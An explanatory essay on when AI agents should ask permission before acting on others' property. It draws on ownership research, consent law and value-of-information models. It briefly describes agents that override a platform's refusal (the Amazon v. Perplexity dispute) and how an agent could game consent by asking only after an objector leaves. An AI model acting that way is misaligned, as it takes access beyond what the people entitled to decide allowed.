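# When AI agents should ask permission to use other people's property instead of guessing the ownership rule

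## What an agent needs to know before it touches someone's property

An AI agent is a robot or program that acts on things to carry out a task for someone. It might put dishes away, move files or cancel a booking. Many of those things belong to someone other than the person who set the task, and the rules about who may do what with them vary between households, workplaces and countries. A designer can build the agent to guess the owner and the rule, or to ask. A small example, such as a kitchen table, is the easiest way to see what the agent would need to know in either case.

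A mother tells the household robot to clear the table. The table holds a mug of cold tea, a laptop the father borrowed from a colleague, a drawing their six-year-old daughter made the day before, and an umbrella a dinner guest forgot. The instruction covers all four, but "clear" does not specify what to do with any of them. The robot could wash the mug or just carry it to the sink. It could put the drawing in a folder or in the paper bin.

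The mother is the *user*, the person who gives the agent its task. She tells the agent what she wants, but carrying out the task may involve things she doesn't own. In Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people’s stuff*, Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction at Tufts University, gives the example of a robot that is ordered to build a fence and takes the neighbour's boards without asking.

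The *owner* is the person or group that the applicable rule treats as entitled to decide about a thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three rights that researchers often attribute to owners: to use the thing, to decide whether others may use it, and to give or sell it. Some theorists think that one of these rights is the core of ownership. Others think ownership is a bundle of rights, any of which may be missing. The laptop example shows why the bundle view is appealing. The father may use the laptop this week but may not sell it, and he and his colleague never discussed whether he may let a robot carry it upstairs.

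An *ownership norm* is a rule about who owns a thing and what others may do with it. Some come from property law and others from custom, such as a family's rule that whoever poured the tea has the mug until it is empty. *The contextual self*, a paper on how the brain encodes objects within and beyond reach, distinguishes this temporary ownership (its example is a glass of wine on a restaurant table) from the lasting ownership people have of a phone or a childhood toy. A robot that checks only for lasting ownership could wash a mug that somebody is still drinking from.

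Finally, the *power to permit* is the standing to make someone else's use of a thing acceptable by agreeing to it. It usually lies with the owner, but an owner may share it or lack it. According to FindLaw, parents under American law have no ownership rights in most of what a child acquires by purchase or gift, but their custodial rights sometimes let them take away a toy or a phone. So the daughter can own the drawing while her mother has some say over where it is kept. It is less clear whether that say extends to putting it in the paper bin.

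### Missing facts and missing norms

The robot needs to know both the history of the things on the table and the family's rules about them. Even with a complete record of who bought the mug, who lent the laptop to whom and until when, who drew the picture, and who carried the umbrella in, it would not know whether this family keeps every drawing or lets the parents throw some out on Sundays. That custom is a fact too, but it is about what people expect of one another, and no further detail about the drawing's past would reveal it. Likewise, a robot with a firm rule against discarding children's drawings can still throw one away if it mistakes the drawing for scrap paper.

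Stories are a good way to show that norms vary, because every reader starts from the same facts. In *Contested Universals*, Espinoza (2023) presented a set of stories to 35 Achuar adults in a village in southeastern Ecuador and to a large online sample of Americans. In the hunting stories, one man searches all day for a wounded animal, and another, who has made less effort, finds it and takes it. In Espinoza's model, the probability of naming the taker as owner was 0.92 for an American and about 0.65 for an Achuar adult. In the land stories, a man finds a good plot, puts down his machete and falls asleep, and a second man, who has not noticed him, decides to build his house there. The probability of naming the first man as owner was above 0.8 for Americans but about 0.38 for the Achuar, who leaned towards the builder.

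This fits how the Achuar hold land. An association of communities has the legal title, and a family traditionally loses its claim to a house plot when it moves away. The Achuar sample is small, one group was interviewed while the other took a web survey, and judging a story is different from acting in a real dispute. Still, the gap between the two groups' answers is wide, and an agent could not have learned which answer to give by inspecting the plot more closely.

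Some goods belong to a group. Espinoza cites "first comer" rules in West Africa that assign land to a lineage, within which further rules settle what each member may do. If an agent asks who owns such a field, "our family" is a true answer, but it doesn't tell the agent who can give permission. Individual ownership can also come with obligations. An Achuar hunter owns the animal he kills, but his neighbours expect him to share the meat widely and would find a refusal odd.

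Who decides about a child's things varies even within one country. *When does ownership matter?* reports three studies, with 854 participants, of how American parents think about children's quarrels over possessions. Parents were most likely to side with the owner when their own child had taken another child's thing, and they more often encouraged sharing when their own child was the owner. The mother might therefore give less weight to her daughter's "no" about the drawing than to a visiting child's.

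Custom also restricts how children spend their own money. Holloway, in *Book Review*, describes a survey in which about 700 pupils in each of four Asian countries judged 25 ways of spending pocket money. Many of the Japanese pupils said they would not use it to buy a friend a snack.

Ownership rules can differ as much between two offices on the same street. In *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, Blazsek and Heintz (2025) gave 629 online participants, about half of them in Britain, short stories in which someone takes a cheap item. In one, Sarah takes strawberries from the fridge at work. Some participants read that colleagues there often help themselves to fruit, and others read that they rarely do. The table shows the share of participants, across all the stories, who called the taking wrong.

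| | Taker knew the custom | Taker did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking fitted the custom | 18% | 30% |
| Taking broke the custom | 67% | 45% |

Blazsek and Heintz found no significant effect of knowledge when they compared all the knowing takers with all the unknowing ones. But ignorance lowered the blame for breaking the custom and raised it for keeping to it, and these shifts largely cancel in the overall comparison. The lower right-hand figure matters for an agent because it shows that nearly half of the readers blamed a person who had no idea that the rule existed. Every taker in the stories was human, so we don't know whether readers would be as strict with a machine.

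### Three kinds of question

An *ownership question* is a question about who owns something, such as "Whose laptop is this?" If the mother answers that it belongs to one of her husband's colleagues, the robot knows that nobody in the house owns it, but not whether it may carry the laptop to the study. Sometimes the reply shows that the robot asked the wrong question. If it asks whose mug this is, she may say that the mugs are everybody's, and the robot then needs to know what people here do with a shared mug that is half full.

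A *rule question* is about the norm, for example "Do guests' things go in the hall cupboard?" A yes covers the umbrella and whatever the next guest forgets. But it helps only if the robot can tell that the umbrella is a guest's, which the answer doesn't establish. The answer also doesn't settle how far the rule extends. Knowing that it may put a guest's umbrella in a cupboard does little to help the robot decide whether it may lend the umbrella to the daughter when it rains.

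The answer to a *permission request* can change what the agent may do. If the robot asks the daughter, "May I put your drawing in the folder?" and she says yes, it may then move the drawing, which it wasn't allowed to do before. Answers to the other two kinds of question don't have this effect. If the mother mistakenly says the guest's umbrella is hers, it still belongs to the guest.

When someone says yes, the robot still does not learn whether that person had the authority to give permission, or whether the permission also covers tomorrow's drawing. It may not even learn who the owner is, because the father can agree to have the laptop moved without mentioning that he borrowed it. People, including preschoolers, tend to assume that whoever grants or refuses permission is the owner. A robot that made the same assumption would wrongly conclude from the father's yes that he owns the laptop.

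An owner may also have given permission without the agent knowing. In another experiment, with 310 participants, Blazsek and Heintz varied whether the taker knew the item was free to take. In the office version, someone had left a note reading "Enjoy!" on the bowl of strawberries, and in one variant the cleaners threw the note away before Sarah saw it. Across the stories, 11 percent of readers called the taking wrong when the taker knew, and 31 percent when the taker did not. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant in a regression analysis. If the difference is real, some people care whether the taker knew of the owner's consent as well as whether the owner gave it.

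### Proceeding without a question

An agent that does not ask can infer from cues who owns the thing and which norm applies, act and accept correction afterward, apply a fixed default, or leave the thing alone.

People routinely infer who owns things, starting in early childhood. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* reviews research showing that two-year-olds take a speaker's claim to a toy as evidence that the speaker owns it. In *Determining who owns what* (2008), three- and four-year-olds assumed that the first character they saw with an object owned it, even after another character had got hold of it. Two-year-olds did so only when the object lay between the two characters when the children were asked. Children also consider what kind of object it is. They assign car keys to an adult rather than a child, and a doll to a girl rather than a boy, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Property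 Values* recounts. They use an object's history too, and can identify the owner of one of three identical objects by remembering who received it earlier.

Adults infer what an owner intends from where an item is placed. Blazsek and Heintz tested this with 307 participants, using written stories. In a story set in an office, strawberries were either in the middle of the table beside the salt and pepper or at the side next to a cell phone. In two others, a train passenger left a newspaper on a seat either alone or with the rest of his belongings, and a shopper put a book either back on the shelf or into a basket. When the placement suggested that the item was free, 16 percent of readers thought it wrong to take it, compared with 70 percent when it suggested that someone meant to keep it. The share who regarded the taker as the new owner was 70 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the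 second. The stories involved only cheap items, and Blazsek and Heintz concede that some readers may have understood "own" as mere possession.

Some ownership cues are more consistent across cultures than others. Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) asked 176 children aged three and five, from seven very different communities on three continents, which of two quarrelling dolls should own an object. The children were most consistent when one doll had made the object, and less so when one had touched it first. In *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, Kikuyu children in Kenya favoured the first possessor more as they grew older, but didn't match German five-year-olds until they were eight or nine. In *Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared* (2024), 79 Dani children in Papua inferred ownership from who controlled permission and whose territory the object was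 in, but not from who they first saw possessing it.

These cues work better for some objects on the kitchen table than for others. Authorship correctly assigns the drawing to the daughter. Territory assigns everything to the family, which is wrong for the laptop and the umbrella. First possession assigns the laptop to the father if the robot first saw it in his hands. The umbrella may look just like two others in the hall, so only its history helps, and the robot may not have been in the room when the guest arrived. These cues are mainly evidence of who owns what. Placement is also some evidence of what the owner would accept, but the robot can't learn from any of these cues what this family does with old drawings.

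The agent can instead act and wait for someone to object. A robot at Yale did this when it reached for a block and a researcher told it "That's mine", Science News reports. This works only if someone is watching and the agent can undo the action. The father can have the laptop brought back from the study, but the daughter may not notice that her drawing is gone until after the paper collection.

With a fixed default, the designer picks one rule for every home, such as treating whatever is on the table as the user's, or moving things but never throwing them away. The agent then needs to know very little on the spot, but the rule reflects the designer's own idea of the norm, which may not hold in some homes. A rule that the first possessor owns the thing would have suited most of the Americans who read Espinoza's land stories but contradicted most of the Achuar judgments.

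An agent needs the least knowledge to leave a thing alone, but doing so leaves part of the task undone. A robot that touches none of the four things has not cleared the table. If it clears everything except the drawing, the drawing is still where the family is about to eat.

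## The argument for asking, and the problem of whom to ask

Asking looks like a way to clear the table without guessing the norm. Most ownership norms tell people what they may do when nobody has given permission. Once a colleague has said "help yourself" to her strawberries, it hardly matters whether people in that office normally share fruit. The case for asking can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises:

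1. A person with the power to permit can make a use acceptable, whichever ownership norm would otherwise decide the matter.
2. The agent can find that person without first settling which norm applies.
3. The person's answer is informed and free.
4. The question costs less than the errors it prevents.

If all four conditions hold, the agent should ask, and it doesn't have to settle which ownership rule applies. Pressure or misunderstanding can invalidate the answer, and whether a question is worth asking depends partly on the interruption it causes. Both points matter only if someone can give permission and the agent can find them.

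### When the owner's yes is not enough

Owners can't always give the permission they are asked for. A landlord owns a flat, but the lease gives the tenant most of the control over who comes in. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of the house he had rented out. The tenant can let a robot in to clean, but a normal lease doesn't allow her to have it take down a wall.

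Someone who borrows money against a car still owns the car and can usually lend it to a friend for the weekend. But loan agreements commonly forbid selling the car without the lender's consent, and under US commercial law the lender generally keeps its claim on the car after a sale.

When people own property jointly, the number who must agree can depend on what someone wants to do with it. France's Civil Code lets any co-owner take steps to preserve the property. Those who hold two thirds of the shares can manage it, and most sales need everyone's agreement. If three sisters inherit a piano in equal shares, one of them can have a robot move it away from a leak, but she can't have the robot sell it without her sisters' agreement.

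The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990 protects "cultural patrimony", meaning objects so central to a Native American group that no single member can sell them or give them away. Richard Corrow bought a set of ceremonial masks from the widow of a Navajo religious practitioner. She had the masks and agreed to the sale, but a jury convicted him of trafficking in them, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1997. Experts in the case disagreed about what Navajo custom allowed, so a buyer who asked before the sale might have heard different answers from different people.

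A defender of the argument can reply that premise 1 is about a person with the power to permit, and that the widow didn't have it. That is correct, but it makes the premise true by definition and leaves the whole difficulty of finding the right person. No single person can permit the sale of the piano, and perhaps nobody could give permission for the masks.

These limits matter less for the small things a household robot does all day, because nearly anyone with some say over an object can give permission to move it to another shelf. They matter when the agent would sell, alter, delete or throw away someone's property, which are also the hardest acts to undo.

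### Three norms and three people

Finding the right person to ask is harder when different norms point to different people. Suppose a grandmother bought a tablet. Her nine-year-old grandson uses it every day, and it stays on a charger in his parents' kitchen. A visiting aunt asks the family's software agent to erase the tablet and set it up for her own children. At least three norms could determine who has to agree.

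| Norm | Whom it names | Facts that support it |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer keeps a thing until she clearly gives it away | The grandmother | She paid for it and never said whether it was a present or a loan |
| A personal thing belongs to whoever regularly uses it | The child | He uses it daily and keeps his photos on it |
| Parents decide about what their children keep at home | The parents | The child is nine and the tablet stays in their kitchen |

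All three answers are plausible. If the tablet was a present, American law on children's belongings alone supports two of them, the child and the parents.

Everyone in the family already agrees on the facts, so more facts won't help. If the agent asks "Whose tablet is this?", the grandmother may say it is hers, the boy may say it is his, and his mother may say that in this house the parents decide. Each of them would be applying a norm. The agent asked to avoid choosing between norms, but it has to choose one to know whose answer counts, which is the circularity in premise 2.

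If the agent instead asks a rule question, such as "Who decides about the children's devices here?", it still has to choose whom to ask. The aunt is a guest and may not know. The mother knows how the household runs, but the grandmother might not accept that household rules cover something she paid for. The agent can rely on the mother's answer only if it already assumes that she has the authority to settle the rule.

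Still, the circularity is only partial. To decide whom to ask, the agent needs to know who owns the thing under a norm, but not what the norm lets other people do without permission or how long someone's claim lasts when they leave the room. Often the owner is the same under every plausible norm. If the mother bought a mug, drinks from it every morning and keeps it in her own kitchen, the agent can ask her without any theory of ownership. It is harder to know whom to ask mostly with presents, loans, inheritances and shared things, where the buyer, the user and the head of the household are different people.

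### Asking everyone whom a plausible norm names

This suggests a partial reply to the circularity. For each norm it considers plausible, the agent lists who could permit the act. If someone is on every list, the agent asks that person. Otherwise, it asks everyone listed and goes ahead only if they all agree. If the grandmother, the boy and his parents all say yes, the agent can erase the tablet without learning who owns it.

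The agent can sometimes ask fewer people. Suppose the family thinks the tablet is the boy's but expects a parent to answer for him on anything important. His mother is then on two of the three lists, and the agent needs permission only from her and the grandmother. It needs at least one valid yes under each norm, or a yes from everyone whose agreement is required where a norm calls for joint agreement, as with the sale of the sisters' piano.

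The main drawback of asking everyone is that people without a real claim get a veto. If each of three people would agree nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all three agree about 73 percent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). Asking only the right person would produce a yes 90 percent of the time. The difference of 17 percentage points is the share of cases in which the person with the power to permit says yes but somebody else blocks the task. With six people, the chance that all agree falls to about 53 percent. In a real family the answers won't be independent, so the loss may be smaller, but each extra person can only lower the chance of going ahead.

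Asking causes social problems as well as interruptions. If the agent messages the grandmother, she learns that the aunt wants to wipe the tablet, which the aunt may have preferred to raise herself. The message also suggests that the grandmother has a say. The family may have got along well for months without deciding whether the tablet was a present, and the agent's question could start an argument about it.

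The procedure fails if the right norm isn't on the agent's list. A designer who knew only the usual American answer to Espinoza's story about the sleeping man and his machete would have the agent ask the sleeper. Most of the Achuar adults leaned towards the man who decided to build, but the agent would not ask him. A longer list guards against this but gives more people a veto. Dropping the less likely norms shortens the list, but the agent is then guessing about norms again, though less precisely than if it had to pick just one.

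Asking also fails when the answers conflict. If the grandmother says yes and the boy says no, the agent knows there is a dispute but not how to settle it. Erasing the tablet can't be undone, so the cautious choice is to leave it alone, but that isn't neutral because it gives the boy what he wants.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent that wants to use a customer's online shopping account could ask the customer or the company that runs the site. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit concluded that an outside firm could need permission from both. Facebook users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, and the firm carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared this to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can lend the key, but the bank can still refuse entry to a borrower who arrives with a shotgun.

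Amazon made a similar complaint about an AI agent when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on a customer's behalf. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when Amazon asked.

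Amazon won the first ruling on March 9, 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The customers' permission did not change her conclusion that Amazon was likely to win, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the order was the first to extend the *Power Ventures* approach to AI agents.

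The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later and threw it out on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The browser runs on the customer's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law on which Amazon relied, applies to a person who "accesses" a computer. The judges concluded that this person was the customer, and that the assistant was the customer's tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

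The court decided who was accessing Amazon, but not whether the customer's permission is enough. It left open whether Amazon could rely on other kinds of law. In comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a footnote in the opinion that preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with users. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon may therefore be breaking a contract, even though the agent's maker is probably not breaking the anti-hacking law.

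The case continues. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents. The court denied the request on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something at odds with what its own servers showed. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the new complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. On December 1, 2026, a federal judge dismissed part of it but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

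An agent that asked everyone named by a plausible norm would have asked both the customer and Amazon, and Amazon's refusal would have kept it out of the store. Whether that result is good depends on Amazon's reasons. Amazon said that Perplexity's system posed security risks. Perplexity said that Amazon wanted to keep out shoppers' agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The appeals court was concerned about the harm a veto could do. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

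In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman sees a problem on each side. If every site could put up legally binding barriers, people would have to check that they had permission for each service they visited. But Amazon had said very clearly that it did not want these agents, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't back that up. He adds that companies will claim more control than they need whenever the law lets them.

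A second dispute shows how hard it can be to ask a platform for permission. On the evening of September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would use the store, and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Websites can refuse automated visitors in advance by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that Amazon's file turned 99 named agents away from the whole site but could not list Muse, because Meta had published no name for it. The terms that Amazon then enforced are an agreement with the shopper and do not bind Meta, so Amazon's refusal was addressed to the customer, who may not have known there was anyone else to ask.

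### When one occupant agrees and another does not

American police face a similar problem when they want to search a shared home without a warrant. They can search if they have consent, but the courts have had to decide whose consent is enough.

In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested William Matlock in the front yard of the house where he lived but didn't ask him for consent to search it. Gayle Graff, who told them she shared a bedroom with him, let them in, and they found nearly $5,000 in cash in the bedroom closet. The Supreme Court held that a person with "common authority" over a place can consent to a search on behalf of an absent co-occupant. This authority comes from shared use and access, not from ownership of the building.

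In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), Janet Randolph agreed to a police search of the family home, but her husband Scott refused. The police searched it based on her consent and found evidence of cocaine. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not rely on her consent against him, because he was present and had objected.

Under these rulings, the police may ask one occupant and search if that person agrees, unless another occupant who is present refuses. They don't have to look for the others. This takes much less effort than asking everyone, but it makes a person's say depend on where they are. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in his dissent that the rule would protect an occupant at the door but not one napping in the next room. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), Walter Fernandez told officers at his door that they couldn't come in. They arrested him and took him away, and about an hour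 later the woman he lived with agreed to a search. The Court upheld the search because he was no longer there to object and the police had lawful grounds for removing him.

An agent could copy this rule and ask whichever family member is in the kitchen. But the rule is easy to exploit. An agent trying to get the tablet erased could wait until the boy had left for school and then ask his father. The majority in *Randolph* saw the danger and said that police may not remove a likely objector from the entrance to avoid the objection. An agent would need a similar restriction on when it asks.

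The agent should also be careful about what it takes from these cases. They decide whether a search was lawful and whether prosecutors can use what the police found, but they don't show that the absent person agreed to anything. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman used her key to let police into what she called "our" apartment, although she had moved out weeks earlier. The Supreme Court held that such a search can be lawful if the officers reasonably believed she had authority over the place, even if she actually had none. Similarly, an agent that reasonably asked the wrong relative might escape blame, but the boy's photos would still be gone.

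*Randolph* has the same circularity. The majority based its rule on widely shared social expectations, reasoning that a visitor would not normally walk in if one occupant invited him and another told him to stay out. They made an exception for households with a recognised hierarchy, such as parent and child. The judges therefore had to rely on custom to decide whose answer counted. They could assume that Americans broadly share that custom, but a designer who sells one agent in forty countries can't assume that people in all of them do.

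A single computer can hold several people's property. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), two people shared a computer but protected their files with separate passwords. A federal appeals court held that one of them could consent to a general search of the computer but not to a search of the other's protected files. By this reasoning, the agent might need separate answers about the tablet and about the photos the boy keeps on it.

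### Who speaks for a community

When land is communal, it isn't always clear what asking the owner means. *Free, prior and informed consent* is the principle that Indigenous peoples should be able to agree to or refuse a project on their land before it starts, with the relevant information and without coercion. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) says that states shall consult the peoples concerned, through their own representative institutions, to obtain this consent. Governments and Indigenous groups still disagree about whether a refusal amounts to a veto. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and it doesn't specify which institutions count as representative.

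The Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia shows why that omission matters. The company that built it signed agreements with the elected councils of all 20 First Nations along the route. Elected councils get their authority largely from Canada's Indian Act and mainly govern reserves. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, whose authority comes from Wet'suwet'en law, said that decisions about the wider territory were theirs, and they opposed the pipeline. In early 2020 their supporters blocked railways across Canada.

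The company could truthfully say that it had asked and that elected representatives had agreed, but it was also true that the hereditary chiefs had refused. Treating either answer as the community's means choosing between the two systems of authority, and asking was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

Canadian courts have not settled the underlying question. Wet'suwet'en and Gitxsan hereditary chiefs brought the land claim in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997). The Supreme Court of Canada held that Aboriginal title belongs to a community as a whole. It ordered a new trial on whether these peoples held such title, but that trial never took place. In May 2020 the federal and provincial governments signed a memorandum with the hereditary chiefs about recognising their title. Several elected chiefs then complained that nobody had consulted them. The company has finished the pipeline,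 which now carries gas.

If the company had needed consent from both the councils and the hereditary chiefs, it could not have built on that route. Opponents of the pipeline would call this the right result. The councils that wanted the jobs and payments would say that people without authority over their affairs had overruled them. The procedure can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides dispute whether the hereditary chiefs' veto was legitimate.

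Bypassing the leaders and asking individual members doesn't help. The Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, turned down an oil company's offer at a community assembly in 2000, but the company kept seeking support from individuals and smaller groups. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the community's right to consultation, and it criticised the company for not respecting the community's own structures of authority. In an assembly, members hear one another's objections before they decide, and collecting separate signatures skips that step no matter how many people sign.

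## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

The last premise of the argument for asking was that a question does less harm than the errors it prevents. That can be false even when the agent knows whom to ask. If the robot asked the six-year-old about every crayon on the kitchen table, she would soon stop answering. The agent needs a way to weigh the interruption against the mistake that asking might prevent.

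### Acting, asking and leaving things alone

Suppose the robot is considering putting the daughter's drawing in the paper bin, and that in this family she decides what happens to her drawings. Let p be the chance that she objects, G the gain from a clear table if she doesn't mind, L the loss if she does, and c the cost of interrupting her. The robot has three options, with these expected values:

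- Act without asking: (1 − p)G − pL
- Ask, and act only if she agrees: (1 − p)G − c
- Leave the drawing where it is: 0

Asking avoids the loss, because the robot leaves the drawing alone if she says no, but it lowers the payoff by c whatever she says. Asking is better than acting when pL is greater than c, which means p must be above c/L. It is better than leaving the drawing alone when (1 − p)G is greater than c, which means p must be below 1 − c/G.

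If G = 5, L = 40 and c = 1, asking is the best option when the chance of an objection is between 0.025 and 0.8. The values of G, L and c are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

| Chance that she objects | Act | Ask | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.55 | 3.95 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 50% | −17.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 90% | −35.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

If the robot estimates a 1 percent chance that the answer will be no, asking isn't worth the interruption, and if it estimates a 90 percent chance, it should leave the drawing alone without asking.

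As c rises, the range of p in which asking is best shrinks from both ends. It disappears when c reaches GL/(G + L), about 4.4 here. Above that value, the robot should never ask. It should act if p is below G/(G + L), about 0.11, and otherwise leave the drawing alone.

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding. In this example it is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)G, and the robot should ask when this value exceeds c. The value is largest at p = 0.11, where acting without asking and leaving the drawing have equal expected value.

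The stakes matter as much as the uncertainty. If the robot wants to carry a mug to the sink, the loss from an unwelcome act might be 2 instead of 40. Asking is then best only when p is between 0.5 and 0.8. If the chance of an objection is 10 percent in both cases, the robot should ask about the drawing but move the mug without asking. A robot that asked whenever it was less than 95 percent confident would ask about both.

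### From an email assistant to language models

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out this three-way choice for software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and used a text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

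Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if the user did not. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, each option's expected value is a straight line, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. (This probability runs in the opposite direction to p.) Asking typically does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than doing what the user wants, so there are two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so LookOut acts only at a higher probability.

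Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the same idea to agents built on large language models. They trace the concept to decision theorists of the 1960s. Their agent has the model estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. For each possible question, the model predicts the likely answers and how each would change those probabilities. The agent calculates how much the question would improve its final choice on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts without asking anything more.

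They compared this agent with alternatives that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a fixed level of confidence, each tuned separately for each setting. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. The new agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty in one comparison, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The new agent was apparently still asking questions that weren't worth the penalty.

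Deciding whether to ask requires estimating probabilities and the burden of interrupting someone, and both are hard to get right. The language models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. They may be even less accurate for property, since the agent has to predict the reaction of an owner it may never have met. Dong and colleagues also applied the same penalty to every question, however many the agent had already asked, and they acknowledge that the burden of real interruptions is more complicated.

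An agent has no reason to ask a question if no answer would change what it does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether language models notice this. They built 43 planning tasks in which the agent could learn some facts only by asking. An optimization program used a measure called minimax regret to calculate how much worse the agent's decision could be without each fact. In one task, the agent had to choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup reduced the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but didn't change the best blend, so the agent had no reason to ask about it. It did have reason to ask about maltose, because the true price of maltose changed the best blend.

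The four models tested uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not, so they were only slightly selective. A household robot with the same weakness might ask which guest owns an umbrella even though it would leave the umbrella by the door whatever the answer.

### When the wrong person says yes

The rule so far applies only when the robot asks someone who can give permission. Suppose the daughter is asleep and the robot asks her father instead. Let r be the chance that the person it asks can't give permission but says yes anyway. If the daughter would have objected, the robot throws the drawing away with probability r, so asking is worth (1 − p)G − rpL − c.

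With r = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, asking is best only when p is between about 0.036 and 0.235. The upper limit falls from 0.8 because a yes from the father gives much less protection. At p = 0.5, asking him is worth −4.5, so the robot should leave the drawing alone. If r is above 0.775, asking him is never best.

The formula can also help the robot choose whom to ask. At p = 0.2, asking the father is worth 0.6. Waiting to ask the daughter is worth 1, even if it is three times as much trouble as asking her father.

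The robot might not know r in advance. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) built an agent that estimates its adviser's reliability while it works. A single number represents that reliability. At zero, the adviser suggests moves at random, and at higher values it increasingly favours the best ones. The agent starts with a probability for each of five reliability levels and updates these probabilities as suggestions arrive. It can also ask for a suggestion, but incurs a penalty for asking.

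In a simulated game of tag, asking for advice used up a turn. When the adviser chose at random, a learning agent soon stopped asking and averaged 0.33 requests per round. An agent that wrongly assumed the adviser was good made about 21.6 requests per round and took more than twice as long to catch its opponent as an agent with no adviser. When the adviser was excellent, the learning agent asked about three times per round and did almost as well as an agent that had assumed a good adviser from the start.

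Learning failed in a second game, in which the agent collected rocks and lost a point for each request for advice. The learning agent never asked, even when the adviser was excellent. It apparently began with too little confidence in the adviser to ask even once, so it never learned how good the advice was. An agent that assumed the advice was good earned 11.8 points per round, compared with 10.2 for an agent without an adviser.

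These advisers were computer programs that shared the agent's goal, so the experiments provide little evidence about relatives with their own interests. A household robot would also get poor feedback, because it learns that the father's yes didn't count only if the daughter complains. If she doesn't notice that the drawing is gone, the robot may come to trust him more. He might predict her answer correctly nine times out of ten, which would make him a good source of information about her wishes, but he still wouldn't have the authority to give permission.

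Answers can also be incomplete. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 19 people played the person who knew the hidden facts. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A standard simulated user, played by a language model, left it out of only 7 percent of replies. An agent that has practised only on simulated users may therefore overestimate how often people's answers will include the fact it needs.

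### Conformal prediction

The rule needs a value for p, and a language model can be confidently wrong about it. *Conformal prediction* turns the model's scores into a set of candidate answers that contains the true one at a rate the designer chooses, without assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities. The robot asks unless the set contains exactly one answer.

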